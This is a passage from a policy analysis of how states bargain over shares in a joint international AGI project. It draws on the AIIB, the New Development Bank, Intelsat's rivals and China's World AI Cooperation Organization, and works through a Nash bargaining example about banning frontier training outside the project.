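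A rough calculation supports him, at least on the direction of the effect. Suppose AGI is worth $10 trillion to whoever builds it first, and a rival can spend $1 trillion on a programme with a 20 per cent chance of winning. Against a purely national American project, racing gains the rival $1 trillion on average. If the rival already owns 20 per cent of the American project, it receives $2 trillion when the Americans win, so racing gains it only $600 billion. If it thinks the United States is only 50 per cent likely to honour the share, the gain from racing rises to $800 billion.

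In every case the rival still does better by racing. If only money is at stake, it would need to own half of the American project and trust the United States completely to be indifferent between racing and stopping. If coming first also brings military dominance, even half would not be enough.

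## Rival institutions founded by dissatisfied states

A state that thinks its share is too small, or doubts that the host will honour it, can bargain for better terms inside the joint project, found another project with states that have the same complaint, or build AI alone.

### When members bargain and when they leave

Lipscy, in *Renegotiating the World Order*, compares international institutions to companies in more and less competitive markets. If members have good alternatives, they can credibly threaten to leave, and the institution has to change or lose them. If the alternatives are poor, unhappy members stay and the old shares stay in place. Development aid is competitive because donors of any size can pay for a road. Crisis lending tends to stay with one institution because the lender has to monitor the whole world's finances, find large sums at short notice and take the blame for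 unpopular loan conditions.

Lipscy tests this idea on the IMF and the World Bank. In the early 1980s Japan campaigned for more votes in both and threatened to withhold money. Lipscy finds that Japan achieved its aims much faster in the World Bank. It became the Bank's second-largest shareholder in 1984, but reached second place in the IMF only in the early 1990s, level with Germany. Because the same country made the same demand of both, this is better evidence than most comparisons of institutions. China fits the theory less well. It has about 6 per cent of the votes in each, far below its share of the world economy, although it has more alternatives in development lending than Japan ever had.

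Leaving can also fail to bring reform. The United States paid the largest share of the budget at UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, but had only one vote. It left in 1984, hoping to speed up reform. By Lipscy's account, serious reform began only in 1999, and the United States stayed away for nearly twenty years.

Morse and Keohane (2014) use the term "contested multilateralism", also the title of their paper, for cases in which a group of states challenges one international institution through another, either an existing one or one they create. The process begins when some members fail to change the institution from within. Nothing changes if they have no alternative, but if they have a credible one and nobody can block a concession, the institution adapts and they don't need a rival. A rival becomes possible when the other members don't believe the dissatisfied states will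 use their alternative, or when they believe it but someone with a veto refuses to give way. The stalled IMF reform of 2010 is an example of a veto, because governments had agreed to the reform and the US Congress held it up.

Morse and Keohane use this account to describe events and do not claim that it explains them. It does suggest that a new institution is often a sign that bargaining failed, so counting rival institutions would understate the influence of threats that worked.

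### The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank and the New Development Bank

The two development banks that China helped to found while Congress delayed distribute power very differently.

| | Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) | New Development Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | 57 states, led by China | Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa |
| Authorised capital | $100 billion | $100 billion, half of it subscribed at the start |
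| Largest shares | China: about 30% of capital and 26% of votes | 20% of capital and votes for each founder at the start |
| Hardest decisions need | Two-thirds of members, with 75% of votes | Four of the five founders, with two-thirds of votes |
| Who can block them | China alone | Any two founders |

China holds slightly more than 25 per cent of the votes in the AIIB, which lets it veto the bank's major decisions, including capital increases, the choice of president and most changes to its charter. This veto is fairly safe. Even if new members took up every remaining authorised share, China would still have about 25.5 per cent of the votes. To push it below a quarter, the other members would need a capital increase, which China could veto. China therefore has the same kind of protection in its own bank that the United States has in the IMF.

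The five founders of the New Development Bank hold equal shares, and none has a veto. To keep their shares equal, each had to subscribe $10 billion, although China's economy was more than 25 times the size of South Africa's. If the same five states wanted equal shares in an AI project that cost $40 billion a year, South Africa would have to pay $8 billion annually, about 2 per cent of its national output. The founders also limited the influence of newcomers by reserving at least 55 per cent of the votes for themselves and capping every other member at 7 per cent.

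Neither the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) nor the New Development Bank has tried very hard to displace older lenders such as the World Bank. The AIIB financed most of its first year's projects jointly with them. In their first decade, the two banks together approved roughly $100 billion, about as much as the World Bank Group commits in one year. Both also depend on international investors for much of their money. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, both stopped new business in Russia, although Russia owned nearly a fifth of the New Development Bank.

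The same five countries also set up a $100 billion fund for currency crises. Under its founding treaty, a member could draw only 30 per cent of its limit unless it had an IMF programme. This supports Lipscy's distinction between aid and crisis lending, since even states that resented the IMF were reluctant to lend large sums in a crisis without its involvement.

The banks' founders had other motives besides dissatisfaction over votes. Asian governments wanted more money for railways and power stations than the existing lenders supplied, and China had large currency reserves and construction companies looking for work. Britain and Germany joined the AIIB against American advice, probably because they wanted contracts and a good relationship with Beijing. Dissatisfaction over votes cannot explain their decision, since both stood to lose from any shift of IMF votes towards China.

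It is also unclear whether founding the new banks gained China anything in the existing institutions. *Contested multilateralism as credible signaling* argues that founding a rival can lead to later accommodation because the money and effort required show that the founders are serious, and it uses development finance as one of its cases. Congress approved the IMF reform in December 2015, the month the AIIB's founding agreement took effect. But IMF members had agreed to that reform five years earlier, and they have not agreed on another shift in shares since.

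### Intersputnik, Eutelsat and Arabsat

Intelsat's history only partly supports Lipscy's theory. In 1964 the Europeans could not build a rival and accepted an American majority, as the theory predicts. But the United States agreed to the 40 per cent cap on its votes before Europe had a rocket that could launch a communications satellite, so a credible European alternative can't have been the main reason it agreed.

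The Soviet Union and eight allies signed the agreement creating Intersputnik in November 1971. Each member had one vote, and a decision did not bind a member that had objected in writing. Mongolia's vote counted as much as the Soviet Union's, but the Soviet Union supplied the satellites, so equal votes gave the other members little control over the service. Forethought notes that Intersputnik stayed tiny compared with Intelsat. A telephone network is worth more when it reaches more people, and most countries with heavy international traffic were already in Intelsat. The Soviet Union joined Intelsat in 1991.

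Intelsat's interim agreement committed members to a single worldwide system. According to Forethought, this ruled out regional systems, and the United States wanted to keep the rule. The permanent agreement replaced it with non-binding consultations. For a while, Europe's need for American rockets gave the United States a more effective means of control. The United States launched the Franco-German satellite Symphonie in 1974 on condition that its owners not use it commercially. This restriction strengthened the case for Ariane, a European rocket that first flew in 1979.

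Arab League states founded Arabsat in 1976, and by 1985 those states could buy satellites from a French company and launches from both Europe and the United States. Eutelsat, a European organisation, was founded in 1977, and Ariane launched its first satellite in 1983. Each system carried traffic within one region, so it did not need worldwide membership to be useful. The members of both systems also stayed in Intelsat.

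Europe wanted work for its space industry, and both Europe and the Arab states wanted control over regional services. Dissatisfaction with votes explains little of their decision to found rival organizations, since Intelsat already recalculated shares every year. Saudi Arabia took more than a third of Arabsat, a share it could never have reached in Intelsat through its own use. Private companies then entered the market too, and Katkin's *Communication Breakdown?* dates substantial private competition to the late 1980s. By 1995, Intelsat's general counsel was describing a mature market with growing national, regional and global competition (Wear 1995, *INTELSAT*).

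A rival AI project would not have Intersputnik's main weakness, because a model is useful to a country even if no other country runs it. But the project could depend on American chips, as Europe once depended on American rockets. If the US government licenses chip exports, it can attach conditions to a foreign project, and each condition gives the buyers another reason to develop their own chips.

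### What a rival AI project would cost

Anthropic's spending on computing in the third quarter of 2026 is equivalent to about $40 billion a year. Matching it would take about 0.2 per cent of the annual output of China or the EU, and 14 per cent of Nigeria's. If the cost of keeping up quadrupled each year for two more years, it would reach $640 billion a year, or about 3 per cent of Chinese or EU output.

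China can already afford to found a rival institution and has strong AI developers, though it is constrained mainly by its access to advanced chips. Its threat to found one is credible even if it never does, so it can demand a large share as a condition of joining someone else's project.

**Europe with partners** such as Japan, Canada and South Korea could also pay for a rival project, but it has little computing capacity and would have to buy most of its chips from American companies. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match the United States or China alone, but that together they can keep a meaningful degree of independence. That may be enough for bargaining, since an alternative can improve the terms of joining the joint project without being as good, as long as it is believable. The multinational partnership proposed by Abecassis and colleagues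 does not exist, and the European Future AI Initiative is far too small to match the leading developers.

Some governments seem to be looking for a common approach. In September, McElroy (2026) argued in *As Trump's America goes it alone on AI* that middle powers must find a workaround, and saw that view as a reason for Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney's visit to Europe. But a visit costs little, so costly signaling theory suggests it should impress Washington less than a large order for chips.

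**Small states** cannot build a frontier project, alone or together. A few can withhold something essential, as the Netherlands could with chip-making machines. The rest gain leverage mainly when two larger projects compete for members. For example, the founders in Forethought's plan would have more reason to raise Luxembourg's tiny free share if China were offering it a better deal.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

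China has created the World AI Cooperation Organization, which could become a vehicle for such an offer. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, warning of an AI "monopoly", according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. Representatives of 29 states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The signatories included Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan. Eight more states, including Iran and Vietnam, signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November it had 38 founding members, and China was the first to ratify the agreement, as 曹 and 孙 (2026) reported in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*.

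The organisation is a forum for cooperation and has announced no plan to build a frontier model together. Its priorities are training, technical exchange, joint research and open-source AI, according to Xinhua's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026). The founding agreement covers decision-making, and members are to follow the principle of sovereign equality, which suggests one vote each but does not settle the voting rule. Membership places no unnecessary limits on a country's own AI development and does not affect its cooperation with non-members, so a state can join without giving up anything it might later trade for a share elsewhere.

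China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes the launch as a push to shape technology governance outside the United Nations system. Xinhua instead presents the organisation as a supporter of the UN, whose secretary-general attended the signing. Most members probably care more about the practical benefits than about this dispute. President Xi Jinping promised developing countries a combined 5,000 training places over five years, or about 1,000 a year. The benefit is modest, but members would give up very little to get it.

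The organisation is therefore currently a weak alternative to a joint AI project. It would become stronger if China offered members guaranteed computing time or its best models. Equal votes would then matter less than who controlled the data centres, as Intersputnik's members found when they relied on Soviet satellites.

### How a ban on outside training changes the bargain

Competition between projects may improve members' terms, but it also produces the race that a joint project is supposed to prevent. A ban on frontier training outside the project would reduce that danger, but it would also remove the leverage members get from being able to leave for a rival project.

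In the mathematician John Nash's 1950 model of bargaining, two equally patient parties who can divide money freely each receive what they could get without a deal, plus half of what the deal adds. Suppose a joint project between Norland, the host, and Estia is worth $10 trillion. Alone, Norland could build something worth $6 trillion after costs, and Estia something worth $2 trillion. The deal adds $2 trillion, so Norland gets $7 trillion and Estia gets $3 trillion.

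| Who could build outside the project | Norland without a deal | Estia without a deal | Norland's share | Estia's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | $6 trillion | $2 trillion | 70% | 30% |
| Norland only | $6 trillion | 0 | 80% | 20% |
| Norland only, and Estia would lose trade worth $1 trillion | $6 trillion | −$1 trillion | 85% | 15% |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Neither legally, but Norland could break the ban and keep half the value | $3 trillion | 0 | 65% | 35% |

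A ban on rival institutions would help Estia if it bound both states, because Norland has more to lose from it. But Norland has the machines and the staff, so its promise is harder to enforce. If the ban stops only Estia, Estia's share falls by a third. Forethought's plan to cut off AI-related trade with states that break the rules would weaken Estia further, unless its partners could impose the same penalty on Norland.

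Before anyone signs, both states are still free to build, so Estia can hold out for 30 per cent. Its position is weaker when the members next renegotiate, because by then it has closed its programme and Norland can offer it less. A project protected by a ban would also have no competitors, so Lipscy's theory predicts that its shares would be as hard to change as the IMF's. Estia should therefore insist that the original treaty include rules for resetting shares and end the ban for everyone if Norland breaks it.

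The treaty could also let a group of dissatisfied members open a second project under the same inspections and safety limits. Approval should depend on safety, rather than on economic harm, which was the subject of Intelsat's consultations. An independent panel should decide, because the first project's owners would have a financial reason to refuse. A second project would preserve some of the members' leverage, but it would duplicate much of the cost and create another set of model weights that could be stolen. It might also revive the race, so the inspectors would need the power to pause both projects at once.
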